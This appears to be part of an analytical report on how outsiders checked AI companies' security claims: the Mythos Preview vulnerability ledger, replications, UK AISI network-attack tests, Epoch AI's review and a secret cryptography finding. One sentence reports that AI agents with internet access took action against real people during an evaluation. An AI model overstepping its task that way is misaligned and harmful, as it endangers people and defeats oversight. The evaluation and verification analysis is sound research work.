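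The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the complete chain of errors, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had described the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

After publication, a reader found that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code that no longer had it. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions, and published the results:

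| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised that the repaired code was safe | Aisle's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 trials on repaired code. Detecting a flaw shows little skill if the model also reports it after it has been fixed. Repaired code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the flawed version, but even a low rate of false alarms is a problem in a large program. If 10 of 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only 10 of its about 510 reports will be real.

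This is why it matters that Aisle chose the code. Mythos Preview started with a whole program, while Aisle gave the models it tested one function and an explanation of its context. For OpenBSD, the prompt also told them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which nearly gave away the answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes a fairer comparison by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

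Fort acknowledged most of these limits. He wrote that the experiments did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaws from start to finish. He never asked them to build a working attack. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at once, so Mythos Preview split the instructions across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this, though several suggested other solutions that Aisle did not test.

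Aisle mainly argued that the system around a model, which decides where to look and filters out false alarms, matters more than the model. The company later used cheap models in such a system to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw, but it did not report doing the same for OpenBSD. Aisle also sells such a system, and it said in a later post, *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that its product matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. Anthropic's critics were therefore relying on a company that had its own product to advertise. According to the essay on whether Mythos was overstated, Schneier, who cited Aisle's work, also appears to advise the company.

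Newport treated the replication as strong evidence of hype and counted it twice, once from Aisle and once from the head of Hugging Face, who was describing the same experiment. The replication better supports a narrower point: skilled attackers with a good search system could already find some of the simpler flaws, so keeping Mythos Preview private did not stop them from finding those flaws. That makes restricting the model look less useful, but repairing software look more urgent. If cheap public models can do much of the work of finding flaws, Anthropic was exaggerating how special its model was without necessarily exaggerating the danger to everyone's software.

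### Claude Fable 5 and the nine-week delay

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Sceptics could fairly ask how such a grave danger had become manageable so quickly.

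Anthropic did not release the same abilities to the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers check each request for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some of those requests instead. Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, went to organisations that already had access. This matched the plan of 7 April, when Anthropic said it hoped to offer such models widely once it had safeguards, which it would try first on a less capable Opus model. The restrictions also meant that ordinary customers could not freely use the ability that had made Mythos famous, which would be odd if the April announcement had been an advertising campaign.

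The delay gave defenders a head start, but nine weeks was not long enough to finish the repairs. If Anthropic reported a flaw on the day of the April announcement, its 90-day period ran until 6 July, and the extension ran until 20 August. Fable 5 came out before either date. Much of the software that worried Anthropic could still have been vulnerable, so the safety of the release depended on the classifiers rather than on the repairs. The head start was also shrinking because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on public sale, did about as well as Mythos Preview on many general hacking tests, though apparently not at finding and exploiting new flaws.

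I would credit the delay only with letting Anthropic build and test protections and letting its partners repair some flaws they might otherwise have learned about from an attacker.

The public had access to Fable 5 for only three days before Anthropic suspended it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Access later resumed. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals, which made April's emergency restriction a regular part of how it sells its models.

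## How outsiders checked the Mythos claims

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders could inspect only the few flaws that software makers had already patched. Over the next eight months, Anthropic opened a public ledger of its findings, a UK government institute tested the model, and the research group Epoch AI pooled the public results. This evidence largely confirms that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building attacks, but it is much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws.

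### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic could not safely describe unpatched flaws in April, so Carlini and colleagues published hash commitments for some of them. A hash commitment is a short, fixed-length code that a hash function computes from a secret text. Nobody knows how to recover the text from the code, but once the text is released, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text was not altered.

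Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an imaginary video player called VidBox.

1. She writes down the finding: "VidBox 4.2 crashes if a file gives its length as a negative number."
2. She adds a random string of 32 characters.
3. She runs the sentence and the string through the hash function together and publishes the resulting code, which might begin 7d20e9.
4. Three months later, after VidBox's makers have fixed the flaw, she publishes the sentence and the string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the code matches.

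If she had changed "4.2" to "4.3" in the meantime, the code would have come out completely different.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected a flaw in VidBox could hash a million likely sentences within seconds and look for a match. If each of the 32 characters has 16 possible values, every sentence has about 3 × 10^38 versions, too many to try. For its ledger, Anthropic hashes a structured document rather than a single sentence. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document includes the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic does not mention a random string, but a document this specific would be very hard to guess.

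A matching hash proves that the text has not changed since the hash became public, but not that the flaw is real or serious, because anyone can hash a false claim. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A match also does not prove that the list is complete, because someone could hash twenty guesses, wait to see which one came true, and reveal only that one.

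Anthropic makes this kind of selection harder by never removing a hash from the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws an unrevealed finding, it marks the hash as withdrawn. Outsiders can count the withdrawn findings but can't read them to see whether Claude was wrong.

The dates on the ledger are weaker evidence than they look. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and it can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. If an entry dated 1 July first appeared in an update on 26 August, the hash proves only that the text existed by 26 August, and only if someone outside Anthropic kept a copy. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the opening count of 1,596 reported flaws the day after the ledger appeared. A similar post containing the hashes would have shown that they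 existed by that day.

The 15 hashes in the April announcement have a firmer date because Anthropic published them in a post that many people read at the time. They cover attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software, among other things. Anthropic promised to reveal the document behind each hash by the end of the flaw's disclosure period. That period starts when Anthropic reports the flaw, so a late report also delays the reveal.

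### The ledger in November 2026

The ledger covers open-source software and includes findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers, the people who look after the software | 5,087 |
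| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Many findings in the table skipped a stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Of the 6,009 findings the outside firms had confirmed, only 1,862 had been reported. Some of the other 4,147 confirmed findings duplicate known bugs, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are still waiting to be reported because it lacks the capacity.

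The 94.2% figure applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic did not choose those at random. In its first results, published in May, all 1,752 reviewed findings had been rated high or critical by Mythos Preview. A candidate can be any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced. A hypothesis about a minor weakness is probably less likely to be real than a serious flaw with a working demonstration, so the rate among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates could be much lower.

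The published counts are not enough to determine how much lower. The share of all candidates that are real would be 16% if every unreviewed candidate were false, 57% if half of them were real, and 99% if all of them were.

"Real" is also a generous category, since it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could not normally reach the affected code.

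### Does this answer the complaint about false alarms?

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie had asked for the rate of false alarms in the model's "unfiltered output". The ledger shows only that the findings Anthropic picks out for review are usually real. This counts against the fear that Claude mostly produces plausible nonsense, but the rate for unfiltered output is still unknown.

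Anthropic could estimate what share of the candidates are real flaws, to within about 5 percentage points, by having the firms review a random sample of 400. That would add only 6% to the reviews the firms have already done, and publishing the result would not help an attacker.

Schneier and Lie also suspected that the model would do best on widely used software that resembled its training data, and worse on industrial controls or medical devices. A ledger that covers only open-source projects cannot show whether they were right.

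Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the discoveries in the first figures but objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. The low number of patches has some innocent explanations. Anthropic said in May that maintainers were overloaded, that some had asked it to slow down, and that it probably missed fixes released without a public notice. By November, maintainers had still patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

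Those 629 patches are still the best evidence in the ledger. Anthropic hired the reviewing firms, but maintainers generally have no stake in Anthropic's reputation and have plenty of other work, so they are unlikely to patch code that has no flaw.

### How serious were the flaws?

Outside checks supported Anthropic's claims about severity less strongly than its claims that the flaws were real. In the November ledger, the outside firms gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 findings. But they rated 189 of those findings critical, while Claude had rated 302 that way.

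Even this comparison probably makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are, because the ledger leaves out many reviewed findings and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the severe ones. Of the findings in the ledger that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. In May, Anthropic published results for all the reviewed findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and the figure was 62%, counting false alarms as failures.

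Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude does not see. That may be true, but a maintainer is also more likely to know whether a flaw matters in practice.

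By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws as high or critical severity. That is a large number for a few months' work, but the thousands Anthropic announced in April were still an extrapolation, and its estimate for critical flaws alone was probably too high.

### Garrity's audits

Because the ledger is public, outsiders can check Anthropic's record-keeping as well as its model. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that ten findings were still undisclosed after the 90-day deadline, and that the ledger had not changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity also thought Anthropic's policy was inconsistent about when it would publish. In one passage, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch.

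After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings, while the ledger below it marked only 202 as fixed. Eighteen of the revealed flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had already found them. Garrity also noticed that 247 entries were withdrawn or duplicates, more than were fixed, which made him doubt Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were real.

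The withdrawals are weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit gives it a new hash. Part of the mismatch in totals may also be harmless, since the ledger hides most details until the disclosure period ends. But Garrity was right to be suspicious of the totals. In November, Anthropic lowered three of them after discovering that it had reported many findings more than once.

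### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and set its own tasks, so it did not depend on Anthropic's choice of findings. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

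A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
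|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No figure in the text |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | No figure in the text |

Ten attempts per model are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time. Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

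These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance on Opus 4.6. They give less support to the idea that it was far ahead of every other model, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version. But according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners had the later version, so the first government results understated the capabilities available to them.

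AISI's test networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no staff trying to stop an intruder, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

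The consultancy Booz Allen later tested AI models against a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos, out of 18 American and Chinese models, completed the intrusion. The models had no supporting software in the test, but real attackers would, so the ranking may be a poor guide to what different models could do in practice.

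AISI's tests also quickly became too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in one of AISI's older test sets every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

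Government testing can also stop. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents with internet access took action against real people during an evaluation. At the start of October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

### Epoch AI's review

AISI did not test the most famous claim in Anthropic's announcement, that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in real software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic had praised the two skills together.

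To compare models' skill at exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and measured each model against the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview clearly better.

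It also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics who relied on those results reported them correctly, but the results did not describe the model Anthropic gave its partners.

The index is not fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI attributed much of the lead to four sources: AISI's networks, a set of cryptocurrency contracts that Anthropic built and tested, and two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development Anthropic had supported. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI had full records of the other models' runs but only summary scores for the April version of Mythos Preview. None of this suggests that the scores are wrong, and AISI's results also show Mythos Preview ahead, but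 the size of its lead is less certain.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos is far better than earlier models at finding flaws is harder to support. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded publicly by 21 notable organisations. In April the number was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. This rise fits Anthropic's claim, but Project Glasswing's free credits, which paid for this work, could also explain it. Organisations that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model.

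Separating the two explanations would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code. The closest thing to such a test was probably the scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five security flaws. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an exceptionally well-checked one, but the result suggests that older models could already find much of what was there.

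The security company XBOW reached a more favourable conclusion. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. But XBOW found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often did as well or better for less money. Mythos Preview may therefore have been better per attempt but offered little advantage to an attacker on a fixed budget.

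Epoch AI thought that Mythos's real advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That could still make a large practical difference, since checking reported flaws is now the slowest part of the work. Anthropic was right about exploits, but it overstated how much the large number of discoveries showed about its model. Schneier went too far in the other direction when he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

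### Comparing the checks

| | Later disclosure | Government testing | Pooled public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow: at least three months for most flaws, and often longer | Fast: first results the same month | About two months |
| Independence | Maintainers judge the flaws, but Anthropic chooses which to report | AISI sets the tasks, but the company supplies the model | Epoch AI had no say in the model's release, but it used many company figures |
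| What it can miss | False alarms that nobody reviewed, and whether an older model would have found the same flaws | Performance against active defenders, and versions it did not test | Differences in budget, and skills that no good benchmark measures |

The speed of these checks matters because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, before all this evidence was available. The ledger then showed 27 fixed flaws, and Epoch AI's review came out two days after the release. Of the three checks, only the government tests were far enough along to inform a public debate about the release.

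Government testing is therefore the most useful check when a company has to decide quickly, provided that the tests are hard enough and the institute publishes the results. Disclosure is better for settling an argument afterwards, because anyone can examine a patched flaw in real software. Pooled evidence is the best protection against a misleading comparison, because neither AISI's tests nor the ledger would have shown that some sceptics had been using the wrong version of the model.

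### Why biology is harder to check

Software flaws are unusually easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues had previously sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and every one was real. Instructions from a model for making a pathogen are harder to check, because somebody would have to follow them, which takes weeks in a laboratory and could create the danger the test was meant to measure. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did in its trial with novices, but then they have to argue about how well the substitute represents a weapon.

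Later disclosure works because a patch makes the secret much less dangerous. There is usually no patch for a method of making a virus more harmful, so a company that published a hash of the method's description might never be able to reveal the description itself. It could instead show the description to a trusted reviewer, but then the public would have to rely on the reviewer's word rather than check the description against the hash. A way to evade the screening of DNA orders is a partial exception, because suppliers can improve their screening and the details may then be safe to publish.

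Hash commitments could still help with the non-hazardous parts of a biology assessment. A developer could publish a hash of its pass marks and its rule for combining results before running the tests, then reveal both with the verdict. Nobody could then accuse it of moving the threshold after seeing the scores.

The UK and US institutes already test models for biological risks, but those tests usually have to stop at written answers or harmless laboratory work. In a cyber test, by contrast, AISI can build an imitation company network and let a model attack it from start to finish. Governments also have stronger reasons to keep the results of biological tests secret.

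Outsiders would also have less evidence to pool if a claim concerned biological weapons. Epoch AI could draw on public records of software flaws, reports from companies that had used the model, and complaints from unimpressed maintainers. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of failed attempts to make a biological weapon, and the few people who know of such attempts have good reason not to publish what they know.

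## The joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but they gave outsiders nothing to test. Claims about code-breaking should be easier to check than claims about biology, because anyone who can break a code can prove it by decoding something.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing one program will not remove them. The companies named no algorithm, published no method and gave no date more exact than "recent months".

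The companies were announcing a dangerous finding, not the crossing of a capability threshold, so the announcement triggered no safeguards written in advance. They chose their own measures, such as restricting access to the findings and making their models less able to help develop new attacks. Outsiders cannot hold them to much of this. Their clearest promise was to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

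The companies also did not explain how much of the work the models had done. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the AI models had found the weaknesses. But the companies credited their researchers, which they would be unlikely to do if they were advertising the models.

### A week of warnings

The public heard about the discoveries in a confusing order. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The same day, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes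 Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a separate statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA wrote that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the faster move.

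Many people assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) corrected this on 3 December. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. The companies had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when".

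| What the companies told the public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Each company found weaknesses separately | Nothing, without dates or records |
| The weaknesses affect some cryptography that protects the internet | No named algorithm, only hints in official advice |
| The new post-quantum standards are unaffected | The standards are public, but nobody could test them against the hidden methods |
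| There is no immediate threat to the public | Nothing about the cost or speed of an attack |
| The companies promptly told the US government | Officials confirmed the reports, but not when they received them |
| Both companies will switch their systems by mid-2027 | The encryption on public websites and apps, but not on internal systems |

### Reading between the lines of the NSA's advice

Experts could draw inferences from the NSA's guidance. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves smaller than 384 bits, and suggested RSA or a 384-bit curve as a stopgap. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main families of public-key cryptography in use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that someone had probably weakened 256-bit curves, which protect much of the internet. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend RSA, even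 as a stopgap, if it were broken.

Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, was less convinced. According to int08h, he pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256, the most widely used of the curves in question, from its approved list a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence of a new attack. That is a fair objection to relying on the list alone, but Valsorda had also noticed that the NSA now accepted a combination of old and new encryption it had previously advised against, apparently because this was the quickest upgrade available. Bruce Schneier then reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027.

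Cryptographers may call a system "broken" even when the weakness found in it is modest. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number *k*, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. It is easy to compute the public key from *k* but very hard to recover *k* from the public key. On a curve with *n* points, the best publicly known general method for recovering *k* takes about √*n* steps. A 256-bit curve has about 2^256 points, so this method takes about 2^128 steps, which cryptographers call 128 bits of security.

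Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, relayed speculation that a new method needs only about *n*^(1/3) steps. For a 256-bit curve, that would be about 2^85 steps, roughly 7 trillion times fewer than the 2^128 that current methods need. Cook roughly estimated that the energy for such an attack would cost around $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would still need 2^128 steps, which fits the NSA's advice.

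The rumour's match with Valsorda's analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis had been public for three days and anyone inventing a rumour could have made it fit. On 7 December, EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* reported that Eli Ben-Sasson, who runs the blockchain company StarkWare, had given the same estimate. He may have heard the same rumour, which neither AI company had confirmed.

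### How independent were the confirmations?

The two rivals' separate discovery of weaknesses is significant, but their joint statement is the only evidence outsiders have for it. Each company's work would help to confirm the other's if both had found the same weakness, but the companies did not say whether they had. If the weaknesses were different, only one company found each. Without dates, outsiders also cannot rule out that one company started looking after hearing that the other had succeeded.

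The NSA is better placed than almost anyone to check whether the discoveries are real. It has a large staff of mathematicians and, unlike a customer reading a system card, could examine the attack itself. Alarming the operators of classified networks over a mathematical mistake would also embarrass the agency, so its warning is good evidence that at least one discovery is real. Its view of the size of the threat is less independent, because the three agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

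Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether British experts had checked the mathematics. Whitehouse's statement was a valuable second confirmation if they had, but otherwise he was passing on the NSA's conclusion. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but its agreement adds little evidence.

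Moving to the new standards years early is expensive, so Anthropic and OpenAI probably believe their own warning. But the government was asking everyone to hurry, and the two companies already had a reason to switch because of the prospect of quantum computers. Chrome's deadline is more specific, since it singles out P-256, and it will inconvenience other companies. Google may have acted on the same private information, though, since Cloudflare, which also backed the NSA's call, said officials had briefed it.

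Almost all of this evidence may therefore come from the same reports by Anthropic and OpenAI. There is still good reason to believe the companies found something real, mainly because the NSA could check. There is much less evidence about how serious it is. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, which suggests its officials did not expect a sudden collapse.

### What the silence cost

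The NSA had described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Its joint statement with the other agencies that day was much calmer. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

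They are probably compatible. An attack that costs $100 million is a serious danger to state secrets but not to an ordinary bank account. Whitehouse described the threat similarly, saying that it would remain "the domain of national security" and that he did not expect criminals to exploit it. One sentence about who could afford the attack would have prevented a lot of confusion.

Officials also left people to guess which systems to fix first. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advised assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that he then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. This was reassuring, but the research could still have weakened RSA-2048, and the companies did not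 publicly clarify whether it had.

Soghoian worried that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that programmers put in before 2000 to fix software that stored years as two digits. Hasty changes can take important systems offline. He also understood that the experts best able to correct a false rumour could not do so, because they had sworn to keep the details secret.

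Secrecy also made suspicion easier. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) speculated that the NSA had known about the weakness for years and used it for surveillance. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts slightly against this, but an intelligence partner would be unlikely to say otherwise. Outsiders can neither support nor refute the theory without knowing the method or its history.

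*Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Silence was not the only cause of the fall. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) notes that rumours about AI and encryption were circulating before the NSA's warning. Bitcoin also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments. If the companies really have weakened such curves, investors had good reason to sell, and a full explanation might have lowered the price further.

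### Why the companies might still be right

A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic system means changing browsers, servers, payment systems and devices worldwide. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish this work, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If the companies published a practical attack now, some attackers could use it long before defenders had finished.

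The companies also could not simply adopt the 90-day limit that Anthropic uses for software flaws, because publishing the method could expose old secrets even after every system had switched to new encryption. Spies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption does not protect those copies. This is a reason to keep the method secret for longer, but also to replace the old encryption quickly, since spies can record more vulnerable messages until then.

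Secrecy may not last long. If two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The closeness of the two discoveries makes the companies' claim more believable, but it also makes their silence less useful. Wealthy states with expert mathematicians are the attackers most likely to rediscover the method and most able to pay for an attack.

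These arguments strongly support withholding the method, but they are weaker reasons for withholding the algorithm's name. A name would help rivals focus their search, which mattered before 2 December. By 5 December, the NSA's advice, Chrome's deadline and Schneier's source all pointed to 256-bit curves. Attackers already had a good clue if these sources were right, while ordinary organisations still lacked a clear instruction. If the sources were wrong, thousands of engineers might have been replacing the wrong thing first. In either case, naming the affected family by then would probably have helped defenders more than attackers.

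### Solving a public challenge

The companies could have provided much stronger evidence without publishing a method. Suppose the rumour about elliptic curves is correct. An outside cryptographer could set a challenge as follows:

1. She chooses a curve smaller than those in use, say 168 bits.
2. She derives a public key from a phrase everyone can see, such as that morning's newspaper headline, so that nobody knows the matching private key.
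3. The company runs its attack and publishes the private key.
4. Anyone can compute the public key from the private one on a laptop and confirm that they match.

The standard method would need about 2^84 steps to solve this challenge. If each chip performed a billion steps a second, a million chips would take about 600 years. At the same speed per chip, a method that needed 2^56 steps would take a thousand chips about 20 hours. A correct answer would therefore be very hard to explain without a new attack. But no one could tell from the private key how the company found it.

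The demonstration would still reveal which family of cryptography is affected, and the size of the key would show the attack's minimum strength. The company could hide its full ability by solving an easier challenge than it could manage, as long as older methods couldn't solve it. The demonstration would also confirm to rivals that a solution exists, which can remove the risk of spending years on a problem that has none.

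Some attacks are harder to demonstrate this way. int08h asked whether an attacker would need only the public key, or also many signatures from the same device or a huge table computed in advance. If the attack needed signatures, the challenge would have to include them, and rivals would learn an important detail. A challenge also would not prove when each company made its discovery. The companies could have published hash commitments at the time to prove that.

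### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they have certain information without revealing it. Google used one in March 2026, when it estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break 256-bit elliptic curves. In its paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations that such a computer would run, because they could help an attacker.

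Google wrote a program that checks whether a secret circuit correctly adds points on the curve Bitcoin uses, testing it on nine thousand random cases. Google then ran the program inside a tool that produces a proof that the program ran and the circuit passed, but does not reveal the circuit. Nine thousand cases are enough to catch most bad circuits. A circuit that gave the wrong answer 0.1% of the time would have only about a one in 8,000 chance of getting every case right.

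The proof covered only this one operation, but the researchers argued that this was enough to support their estimate for the whole attack. It did not show that anyone could build the computer. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the attack needed 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, while the record in July was just under 100.

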